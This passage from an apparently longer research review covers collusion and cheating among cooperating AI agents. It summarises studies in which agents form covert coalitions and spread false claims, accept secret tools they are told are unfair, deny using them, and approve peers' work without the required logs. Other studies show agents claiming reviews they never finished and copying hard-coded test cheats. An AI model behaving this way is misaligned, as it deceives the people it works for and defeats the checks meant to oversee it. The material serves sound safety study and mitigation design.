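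The statistical evidence for this explanation has weaknesses. Sonnet 4.6 was given the outcome of each run when it labelled the transcripts, which may have biased the labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The safety document also seems to work differently, since it improved the sepsis scores without leading agents to test more or find more problems. Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

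All five models in the follow-up were Claude models, and every agent was honest. A safety lead that can edit any file would be an attractive target in a team with a compromised member. Wang and colleagues' attacks on ChatDev did the most damage in the last phase in which an agent could change the code. A company could reduce this risk by letting the lead block a release and request changes but not edit the code, though Srinivasan and colleagues did not test such a lead.

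## Coalitions inside a cooperative team and how to measure them

A team can contain a coalition, a few members who cooperate at the expense of the rest, though the harm done by Shen and colleagues' consultancy did not depend on one. For example, a programmer agent and a tester agent might privately agree to keep the two easiest tickets for themselves. Their teammates would get tickets that suit them less and the project would take longer, even though every agent was busy and none had broken a rule.

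### Why the messages are weak evidence

Agents' messages to each other are unreliable evidence of a coalition. Members of an honest team also write messages like "You take the search ticket and I'll take payments." Whether this is collusion depends on whether other agents would have done those tickets better, which the message does not show. Agents can also plan to collude and then fail to do it, or favour each other without discussing it.

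*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how the agents' choices affect the team's result. It also uses a language model to rate the signs of collusion in the messages from 0 to 5. To check these ratings, three people rated 36 of the same transcripts. The model's ranking of the transcripts had a correlation of 0.67 with the people's on whether collusion had occurred (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlations were only 0.37 and 0.42 on two questions about manipulating other agents, where the people also agreed less with each other.

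### Regret and the coalition's advantage

Colosseum runs on *Terrarium* (2025), an earlier test framework by some of the same researchers in which agents communicate through shared records. Each task is a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which every agent controls one or more variables and picks a value for each from a fixed list. In a ticket task, for example, an agent's variable is which ticket it takes. A joint reward scores the combination of all the agents' choices. Each agent has only part of the information that determines the score, such as its own skills, so the agents need to talk to find a good combination.

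In Colosseum's tasks, the joint reward F for a set of choices x is the sum of the rewards r credited to the individual agents:

F(x) = r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + rₙ(x)

The team's regret is the gap between the best score it could have reached, with the choices x*, and the score it did reach:

Team regret = F(x*) − F(x)

Each agent also has a regret of its own, δ. This is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. The coalition's gain, which Nakamura and colleagues call coalition advantage, compares the two groups:

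Coalition advantage = (average δ of the other agents) − (average δ of the coalition)

An invented example shows how the two measures work. Four agents each choose one of five software tickets. The table lists the points each agent would earn for each ticket. Agents that choose the same ticket earn nothing.

| Agent | Payments | Search | Login | Manual | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
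| B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The best plan gives payments to D, search to C, login to A and the manual to B, for 9 + 9 + 5 + 5 = 28 points. But A and B privately agree that A will take payments and B will take search. A also tells D, falsely, that someone is already writing the manual. C takes login and D takes the tests, so the team scores 7 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 20. Its regret is 28 − 20 = 8.

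Given what the others chose, A, B and C could not have earned more by switching, so each has a regret of 0. D earned 2 but could have earned 4 by writing the manual, so its regret is 2. The pair's average regret is 0 and the other agents' is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1, so the coalition advantage is 1.

That number greatly understates what happened. Compared with the best plan, A and B together gained 4 points, while C and D lost 12. Coalition advantage counts only D's poor choice among the remaining tickets and leaves out the good tickets that A and B took first. If D had disbelieved A and written the manual, coalition advantage would have been 0, but team regret would still have been 6. Team regret can overstate a coalition's effect, since an honest team that planned badly could also lose 8 points. Both measures need a comparison with an honest team on the same task.

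### Where a coalition has power

Nakamura and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, agents acting for software engineers claim tickets that differ in priority, effort and required skills, and the team loses points when two agents claim the same one. In the second, agents for hospital departments schedule patients, while a separate provisioner agent moves supplies between hospitals. In the third, agents schedule meetings without knowing all of each other's commitments.

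In the hospital, the researchers instructed coalitions to pursue one of three goals. A covert coalition was to increase its own reward without reducing the team's. A self-promoting one was to increase its own reward whatever happened to the team, and a self-sacrificing one was to damage the team even at its own expense. Team regret here runs from 0 for the best possible result to 1 for the worst. (On that scale, the four-agent example scores 8/28, or 0.29.)

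Covert and self-promoting coalitions that included the provisioner usually gained an advantage, while team regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as for an honest team. Someone who checked only the hospital's overall performance would have missed these coalitions. Self-sacrificing coalitions that included the provisioner raised team regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer ways to influence the outcome and often missed their goals. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that agents with as much control over shared resources as the provisioner need closer monitoring.

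In the ticket task, the colluding agents also tried to persuade the others by presenting poor choices as helpful advice, claiming to be in charge, or offering to trade favours. The researchers tested each tactic in nine combinations of three models and three network shapes. Helpful-sounding advice and claims of authority each lowered the coalition's average regret in five combinations, and favours did so in three. But authority and favours could also raise the coalition's regret to more than 2.6 times its usual level, because the colluders converged on the same ticket and got in each other's way. Each average comes from only five runs, and individual runs varied widely.

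The meeting task tested how far a false claim spreads. Several agents repeated the same lie, for example that a colleague was away all week. In most network shapes, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of liars, but the quality of the schedule fell less than the accuracy of the agents' beliefs. Schedule quality fell further when each liar instead made a claim about a different colleague. Fewer agents believed these claims in networks where everyone was connected directly or through one central agent, probably because they could easily check with someone else.

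### A private channel and no instruction to collude

Instructing agents to form a coalition shows what they can do, but not what they would do unprompted. To test their unprompted behaviour, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents on an honest team a private channel, described in the same neutral terms as the public one, and left the task unchanged. They ran 19 models with and without the channel, ten times each, and also tested pairs instructed to maximise their own joint reward.

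With such an instruction, coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the rating of the messages rose by at least one point in 15. With only the private channel, coalition advantage rose in 11 models, and the rating rose by at least one point in only two. The 11 rises are weak evidence that the channel had an effect, because if each model were equally likely to show a rise or not, 11 or more of the 19 would show one about a third of the time.

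The paper's statistical tests support the same conclusion. Averaged over all the models, the private channel raised the message rating by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The channel reliably increased talk that looked like collusion, but the tests don't show that the pair gained from it. Even the increase in talk was small, about half the one-point difference between "no evidence" and "very weak hints" on the rating scale.

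Nakamura and colleagues use "collusion on paper" for cases in which agents plan to collude but mostly choose actions that do not serve the plan. This was common with the Kimi-K2 models. To test whether it happened because other agents had taken the good tickets first, the researchers let a colluding Kimi pair choose before everyone else. The pair still did little better, which suggests that it failed to act on its plans even when better tickets were available.

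Regret measures can also indicate collusion when a model's messages look innocent. Slides by Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues for a *Cooperative AI seminar* list Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini as models that showed this pattern. The researchers later ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times with and without the private channel. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they had picked this model because it had shown a large effect in the first round, so they treat the result as exploratory. Two agents that coordinate better when they have an extra channel could also gain an advantage without sending any incriminating message.

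Reading the private messages can still help when agents discuss their plans. In 40 pairs of runs with coalitions instructed to collude, an auditor agent read the private channel and reported suspicious agreements to the whole team. This cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The auditor was told to flag any private agreement about who would take which ticket, so it would probably also expose harmless coordination. It would be less useful against a pair that hid its plans in innocent-looking text. In the meeting task, giving every agent a reliable record of the targeted colleague's availability reduced belief in the false claim from 8 of 40 cases to none, although the liars sent about as many messages as before.

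### Agents that accept a tool they are told is unfair

Nakamura and colleagues gave agents the private channel without offering them a choice. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents accept or refuse the secret tools. Each game has four competing agents, so a pair that colludes harms rivals rather than teammates.

In Liar's Bar, players put down cards and may lie about them. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples in an orchard beside a river. The apples stop growing unless somebody cleans the river, and a player can "zap" a neighbour to freeze it for five steps.

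The researchers offered an agent one of two secret tools, either a channel to one other player or strategic hints for the two of them, and said the tool was unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. The table gives acceptance rates for the channel first, then the hints. "Neutral" offers describe the same private tool without calling it unfair or mentioning a fight against the other players, and "ethical" offers list moral objections to using it.

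| Model | Unfair | Neutral | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 81%, 83% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 62%, 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral-8×7B, LLaMA-3-70B, LLaMA-3.1-70B, GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 3%, 0% |
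| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10%, 28% | 100%, 100% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 68% | 100%, 100% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 56% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% | not tested |

The last four models, which are newer, refused the unfair offers more often, though not consistently. Opus 5 always accepted the unfair channel but always refused the unfair hints.

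Models accepted even though they had noticed the unfairness. GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 90% of its explanations for accepting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 88% of its explanations for refusing. The models used similar words to explain opposite decisions, which is another reason to record what agents do.

Removing the instruction to maximise points and survival reduced acceptance in some models. GPT-4.1 then accepted the hints in 14% of cases but still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 68% for the channel and 24% for the hints. The eight open-weight models in the original set of 12 did not change their answers. When the researchers repeated the channel offer with increasingly strong moral arguments, GPT-4.1's acceptance fell to 40% by the tenth offer, while Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every time.

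An alliance could also fail because the partner refused. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of the hint offers it accepted, and Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint offers led to a working alliance.

Agents' later accounts of their decisions were unreliable too. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a neutrally described tool. When the questioner could see only the agent's public statement, Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the tool, Opus 5 never did, and the OpenAI models' denial rates ranged from 0% to 47%. Sonnet 5 also usually denied accepting fair tools, so its denials were not specific to collusion.

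### What the pairs did with the tools

The researchers ran full games with four small open-weight models to see how the tools changed play. In Liar's Bar, the pair with the secret channel challenged 31% of the claims it could, down from 98%, and its average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 80% of the pair's private messages revealed cards, and 74% contained a promise not to challenge the partner.

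Zeng and Rudzicz write that they did not prompt agents to make these promises. However, the invitation they printed for the hint tool includes a commitment by the partner never to challenge the other agent's plays, and they say the invitation for the channel follows the same template. When agents made these promises, they may therefore have been following alliance terms that the researchers had written for them.

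The results also fit the researchers' definition of collusion less well than the researchers suggest. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, is the source of that definition, which requires every colluder to do better than in a baseline and every victim to do worse, whatever the agents intended. In Liar's Bar, the pair clearly gained, but the outsiders' average score barely changed, from 2.99 before the channel opened to 3.06 afterwards. In Cleanup, the pair did the outsiders great harm without clearly helping itself. The outsiders' average fell from 5.54 to 0.32, and the pair's fell from 6.79 to 5.87. The pair zapped as often as before, so it probably aimed more at the outsiders.

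### Whether the tests invite the behaviour they measure

Both studies included control conditions that partly answer two possible objections. The first is that agents with a private channel will naturally use it, and the second is that an offer of a secret tool in a game about lying looks like part of the game.

When Nakamura and colleagues use a neutral channel, with no explicit suggestion to collude, most of the effect on actions disappears. The remaining difference might come from secrecy or simply from having a second channel, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. Giving the same pair an additional channel that everyone could read would help separate them.

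To test whether models accept unfair tools only because they accept everything, Zeng and Rudzicz also offered fair tools that were open to all players. Qwen2.5-72B refused the unfair tools but always accepted the fair ones, so it could tell the two apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both kinds. The other ten models in the original set accepted at least 95% of the fair offers and at least 98% of the unfair ones, so they may accept nearly any tool. The ethical offers show that most of these ten can refuse, but the wording of those offers steers the agent towards refusal by stating that it has "realised" the tool raises ethical concerns.

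The standard offer also said that the game's designer had provided the tool, which might make using it seem permitted. Removing this detail changed little for most models, but Qwen2.5-7B then refused the channel every time and GPT-4.1 refused it about half the time.

Agent teams such as Claude Code's ordinarily have private channels, so giving agents one is a realistic way to test whether they collude. Agents can also collude without a private channel. Those that review each other's work can drift into collusion through the feedback they get, and sellers can do so by watching prices.

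The neutral offers are closest to what an agent would meet in practice, because someone who wants an agent to use a harmful tool has no reason to call the tool unfair. Each of the 16 models accepted the neutrally described channel in at least 58% of cases. But a private alliance may be legitimate in a game, so accepting one is weaker evidence that a model is willing to harm others than accepting a tool after a warning that it is unfair.

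## Two agents that check each other's work and stop checking

Peer verification, in which agents check and approve each other's work, can lead to collusion even without a private channel or a secret tool. An approval protects the principal only if the reviewer has looked at the evidence.

### A rule that leaves only rejection

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduced a game to study this. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reused it for further experiments. In the game, two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember all of them.

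In each episode, each agent first uses tools to do its own task, such as testing a short program to decide whether it has a bug. The software records every tool call in a raw log. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. Their instructions allow an agent to accept the other's work only if it has received the other's log with nothing omitted or summarised.

The agents cannot see each other's workspaces, so they have to send the log by message. But an agent can send only about 1,000 characters per episode, and a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. The agents can therefore follow the rule only by rejecting everything.

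After the verdicts, the software tells both agents whether each verdict judged the work correctly. An agent earns 10 points if its own verdict was right and another 10 if the other agent's verdict on its work was right. The feedback does not mention the missing log. Each agent then writes a private note on why it got the score it did, and the note stays in its memory.

An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept each other's work without the log. Across ten models, Shi and colleagues found at least one collusive episode in 93.6% of runs, but it was never the first episode. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14% with Gemma 4 31B to 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, colluded in 82% of episodes.

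### Why breaking the rule pays

Suppose Bob's work is correct with probability p and Alice has not seen his log. If she accepts, her verdict is right with probability p, so she earns 10p points on average. If she rejects, she earns 10(1 − p). Accepting earns her more whenever Bob is right more than half the time.

Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely, solved 87% of its tasks. At p = 0.87, accepting earns Alice 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. She also gains when Bob accepts her work. If both always accept, each averages 17.4 points per episode, compared with 2.6 if both always reject.

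An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues show why it is hard to set. Let a correct verdict earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1, and let λ be the extra penalty for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. Without the log, the average rewards are:

Accepting: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

Rejecting: (1 − p) − p

Rejecting pays more only if 2p is less than (1 − p)(2 + λ), which means that:

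λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.87, this is 1.48 / 0.13, or about 11.4, so the penalty has to be more than 11 times the reward for a correct verdict. The table gives the same calculation for other values of p.

| How often the peer is right | Points for accepting | Points for rejecting | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 87% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 36 |
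| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 196 |

More competent peers make the problem worse. They submit bad work less often, so the penalty applies less often, and a reviewer that follows the rule more often gets feedback that it was wrong. A developer would also need to know p, which differs between tasks and changes as models improve.

The incentive explains why agents drift towards accepting each other's work, but not why some models drift much further than others. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 83.5% of its tasks and Gemma 4 31B solved 86.0%, so Gemma's agents had slightly more to gain from accepting their partner's work, yet they accepted it far less often.

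### One agent's notes, from rejection to acceptance

Luo and colleagues print the notes of a Qwen3.6-27B agent with a partner called Bob. In episode 2, the agent rejects Bob's work because the log has not arrived. The work is correct, so the feedback marks the rejection as wrong. In its note, the agent plans to accept Bob's work if his answer matches its own findings, "rather than demanding the raw log which is impossible to transmit". It then reinterprets the rule as a requirement for "sufficient evidence".

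In episode 3, the agent acknowledges that the complete log is missing but accepts anyway, explaining that earlier rejections without complete evidence were marked wrong. So the agent still remembers the rule when it breaks it. Agents running on this model gave in after two such corrections on average. After an acceptance that earned points, they accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time.

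In Shi and colleagues' published runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. If an agent was still rejecting when it wrote such a note, it accepted the next time in 63.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. The notes may cause the acceptance, or the same feedback may produce both.

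Other pairs agree openly. One Gemini agent proposed in the chat, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". Among the colluding pairs that Cahyono studied, 5 of 15 Gemini pairs and 4 of 15 DeepSeek pairs began with an explicit agreement, but none of the 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs did.

### What ends the behaviour once it has started

Cahyono asked whether collusion stops when its cause goes away. He let pairs play until both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes, then saved their full history. This let him resume each history many times, changing one thing each time. He used 15 histories for each of three models. All the tasks were code-checking tasks, and each agent had a message limit of 400 characters. Pairs that had never earned points never colluded.

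The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log in the next few episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
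| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward had little effect, even when every episode began with a notice that it had ended. One DeepSeek agent noted in its reasoning that the reward had ended and that it should follow the protocol, but then accepted anyway.

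The penalty applied to every acceptance without the log, whether or not the work was good. This removes the problem of setting λ, because rejecting now scores higher for any p below 1. If partners are right 87% of the time, accepting scores −1.3 points on average and rejecting scores 1.3. But two agents that both accept still average 7.4 points each, compared with 2.6 if both reject, so they have a shared reason to keep accepting. The agents may also not have understood the deduction. When an audit message named the broken rule, GPT-6-Luna broke it less often in all 15 histories, but the other two models mostly kept breaking it.

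Replacing one agent with a fresh copy stopped mutual acceptance only when there was no reward. In that case, the newcomer never accepted without the log, but the remaining agent still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table. When the reward continued, the newcomer also learned to accept without the log. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model.

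Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion with every model, but deleting only part of the memory often didn't. Without the old chat messages, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding, Gemini's collusion rate fell to 45% and DeepSeek's stayed at 100%. Deleting the private notes instead left the rates at 66% for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for Gemini and 90% for DeepSeek. The notes may therefore help start collusion but not be needed to sustain it, since the agents can learn the same thing from their past verdicts and messages.

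A small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that memories of the rewarded episodes sustain collusion. When the agents could remember only their last five episodes, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. When they had their full history, they kept colluding for all ten episodes after the reward stopped.

Repairing the channel worked best. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent and made Bob's work faulty. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, about as often as agents whose memories he had wiped did. The colluding agents could still check work, and they did so once complete logs were available.

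Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so pairs that take longer to start colluding may stop more easily. The type of task matters too. In a small test on database searches, GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after learning that the reward had stopped.

### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Wiping memory removes what makes agents useful over long projects, so Luo and colleagues tried to train the behaviour out of the model instead. Their method, PROVE, rewards a verdict according to the evidence the agent had at the time.

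| What the reviewer received | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, and the work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, and the work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is always better than accepting, however competent the peer is. But an agent that always rejects earns less than one that obtains the log and judges correctly, so the reward does not encourage blanket rejection. A program checks whether the log arrived by comparing the messages with the original text.

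The method also assigns a reward to each step that leads to a verdict. A private note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict, so the agent is penalized if it reasons its way out of the rule in a note. A message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts, because it affects what each of them can verify. The steps an agent takes on its own task earn a reward if its answer is correct. When Luo and colleagues left out this reward for correct answers, task success after four rounds of training was 80.8% instead of 86.7%, and collusion was 25.0% instead of 8.3%.

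The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each. During training and testing, the agents still saw the original points and feedback, which continued to mark their rejections as wrong. On ten new task sequences of ten episodes each, the number of collusive episodes fell from 65 to 1 out of 100. Task success was 86.5%, compared with 87.0% before training, but with so few sequences, the data cannot rule out a drop in task success of about five percentage points.

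The trained agents wrote notes relaxing the rule after 32% of the rejections that the feedback marked as wrong, down from 78% before training. After such a note, they accepted work without the log 9% of the time, down from 72%. In the one remaining collusive episode, an agent had written that it would accept its partner's work if the partner accepted its own, "prioritizing reward maximization". Both agents went back to rejecting in the next episode.

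A trained agent also rarely accepted without the log when paired with an untrained partner, doing so in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69.0% for the partner. The training still worked with a reworded rule and with shorter and longer messages. However, all these tests used the same game, and Luo and colleagues do not know whether an agent trained on one rule about evidence would follow another.

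The rate fell to 1.0% because the agents rejected nearly everything, including the 87% of work that was correct. They had not begun to verify each other's work, since the log still could not get through. The version of the game in which the log fits is a better test of verification. In that version, acceptances of correct work backed by the complete log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of all verdicts, and acceptances without the complete log fell from 47.5% to 33.0%. The 33.0% is probably too high, because the program did not recognise some complete logs that had arrived in a slightly different format. When it compared only letters and digits, the figure for the trained agents was 21.0%.

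PROVE also needs a rule whose evidence a program can check, such as "accept only after the tests pass" rather than "accept only if the design is sound."

### Whether "collusion" is the right word

Both agents earn more by accepting, and their principal loses the check it asked for, which can let defective work through. Before training, 10.5% of the verdicts Luo and colleagues recorded under the message limit approved defective work, which the rule would have blocked. By this standard the behaviour is collusion, even without any intent to deceive.

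Definitions differ on whether this counts as collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Foxabbott and colleagues, 2026) lists three usual ingredients: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. It drops the first two because the harm is the same without them. Some of Cahyono's pairs made an agreement, but in a chat the operator could read. In other pairs, each agent relaxed the rule separately.

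A better reason to doubt the word is that the agents may not be cooperating. A firm in a cartel gives up sales it could win by undercutting the others, because they hold back too. Alice gives up nothing by accepting, because accepting raises her expected points whatever Bob does. Two agents that respond separately to the same feedback will both end up accepting, which looks like an agreement between them. The replacement test supports this reading, since the remaining agent kept accepting the newcomer's work even though the newcomer rejected all of its work.

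The pairs also showed little loyalty. In a test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether the other had sent its complete log, and said that the other agent would lose 10 points if the answer was "no". No colluding agent lied to protect its partner in any of the 60 answers, although the agents had accepted each other's work without the log in 50 of those cases. When Bob admitted that his work might be wrong and asked for a favour, Alice accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases.

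Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, offer another term, normative drift, for agents that give up a constraint when they cannot both respect it and reach their goal. The term fits how the behaviour begins. Jiang and Tang distinguish it from reward hacking, in which the objective itself is flawed, but the game's objective is also flawed because it rewards lucky guesses. Once the reward stops, the agents no longer gain anything by accepting, so "habit" may describe the behaviour better than collusion or reward hacking. Cahyono similarly calls the start of the behaviour a reasonable adaptation and treats its persistence as the problem.

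The choice of word affects which remedy seems natural. Splitting up two agents would not end the behaviour, because it doesn't depend on a bond between them and each agent takes the habit to its next partner. A company would do better to change what it rewards and make sure the reviewer can get the evidence.

### What follows for code review by agents

Agents already review a lot of code that other agents wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub with both an AI author and an AI reviewer, about 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests they identified. In most of them, the same product did both jobs. People may have reviewed many of these changes too. Since September 2026, however, an approval from GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot, can count towards the approvals a change needs (GitHub,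 *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

An AI code reviewer usually has an advantage over Alice, because it can open the changed files and often run the program. It may also get less of the feedback that misled her. According to GitHub, Copilot does not see replies to its comments. A reviewer that remembered which of its objections had delayed good code would have an incentive much closer to Alice's. If most changes are fine, it would learn that asking for more evidence is usually a mistake.

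A reviewing agent may not read all the evidence it has access to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 67.9% of runs, the agents left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

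These agents had no partner and earned no points during the review, so failing to read the evidence is not in itself a sign of collusion. But because reviewers can skip evidence, a company should check the record of what they opened as well as their reports. Reviewers in Shen and colleagues' software teams similarly approved work after running little more than the existing tests.

Alice also had no way to say that she could not tell whether the work was right. She had to accept or reject it, and the feedback treated a rejection as a claim that the work was wrong. A third verdict, "not verified", would let a reviewer follow the rule without making that claim. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) takes this approach to judging agents' results, so that missing evidence leads to no conclusion instead of a favourable one.

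Some evidence suggests that agents break rules less often when they can stop and flag a problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the task description, so an agent could pass only by violating the description. When agents could stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's rate of passing this way fell from 54% to 9%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, and both models are now old. A company would also have to avoid counting every "not verified" verdict as a failure, or reviewers would learn to avoid that verdict, as Alice learned to avoid rejecting.

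Human reviewers say they become stricter when evidence is missing. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a change written by a person. These are stated intentions, and reviewers with a long queue may act differently.

Software could handle part of the check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares an agent's claims with the recorded tool calls wherever a mechanical test is possible, and passes claims that need interpretation to a separate checker. Checking a claim such as "I ran the tests" then no longer depends on the reviewer's trust or on how much text fits in a message. But the record has to be genuine, so it must come from software that neither the author nor the reviewer can alter. *Actions with Receipts* (2026),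 which links each claim in an answer to logged evidence, assumes that both the software running the agent and the software keeping the log are trustworthy. Smyth and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face.

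## How cheating spreads from one coding agent to another

Agents that approve each other's work without evidence learn to do so from their own feedback. Coding agents can also pick up bad habits from the work their teammates leave behind. Most research on this concerns reward hacking, where an agent passes a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. For example, a program may recognise a test and return the expected answer without computing it.

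### A test that correct code cannot pass

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how this cheating starts and spreads. Each task came from ImpossibleBench and included one faulty test. For example, an agent might have to write a function that doubles a number, but the test file lists 9 as the double of 4, so correct code fails. The agents were told not to bypass the tests or treat test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In this example, an honest agent would submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent would make its function return 9 whenever the input was 4.

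Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that worked for three rounds with a shared record. Before submitting, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated even though the record was still empty.

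This increase came from a sentence in the team instructions, not from having teammates. The sentence explained that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 when Vaid removed it from the team instructions. The sentence did not mention cheating, but the agents could infer from it that the software enforced the tests and not the rule.

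From the second round on, agents could see each other's work. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest code. The two groups may have had different problems, some of them easier to cheat on, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

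### Permission and imitation

An accepted cheat could act as permission by showing an agent that the system tolerates cheating. It could also show the agent how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. Four results from Vaid's experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna help to separate these effects.

| | No information about acceptance | Agents know that passing code is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to copy | 6% cheated | 44% cheated |
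| A teammate's cheat in the record | 64% cheated | 96% cheated |

The comparison is rough, because the figures come from separate experiments and the 44% comes from agents that worked alone. Still, permission and a working example each seem to be enough to produce a lot of cheating. Permission led agents to cheat even when they had nothing to copy, and more of them cheated when given a working example with no sign that anyone had accepted it.

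Labelling the same cheat as rejected had a similar partial effect, and most agents still copied it. In one version, the record showed the cheat as accepted, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, though the mention of a penalty may have contributed to the drop.

When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents used it again, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Part of what looks like peer pressure may therefore simply be agents reusing code that worked.

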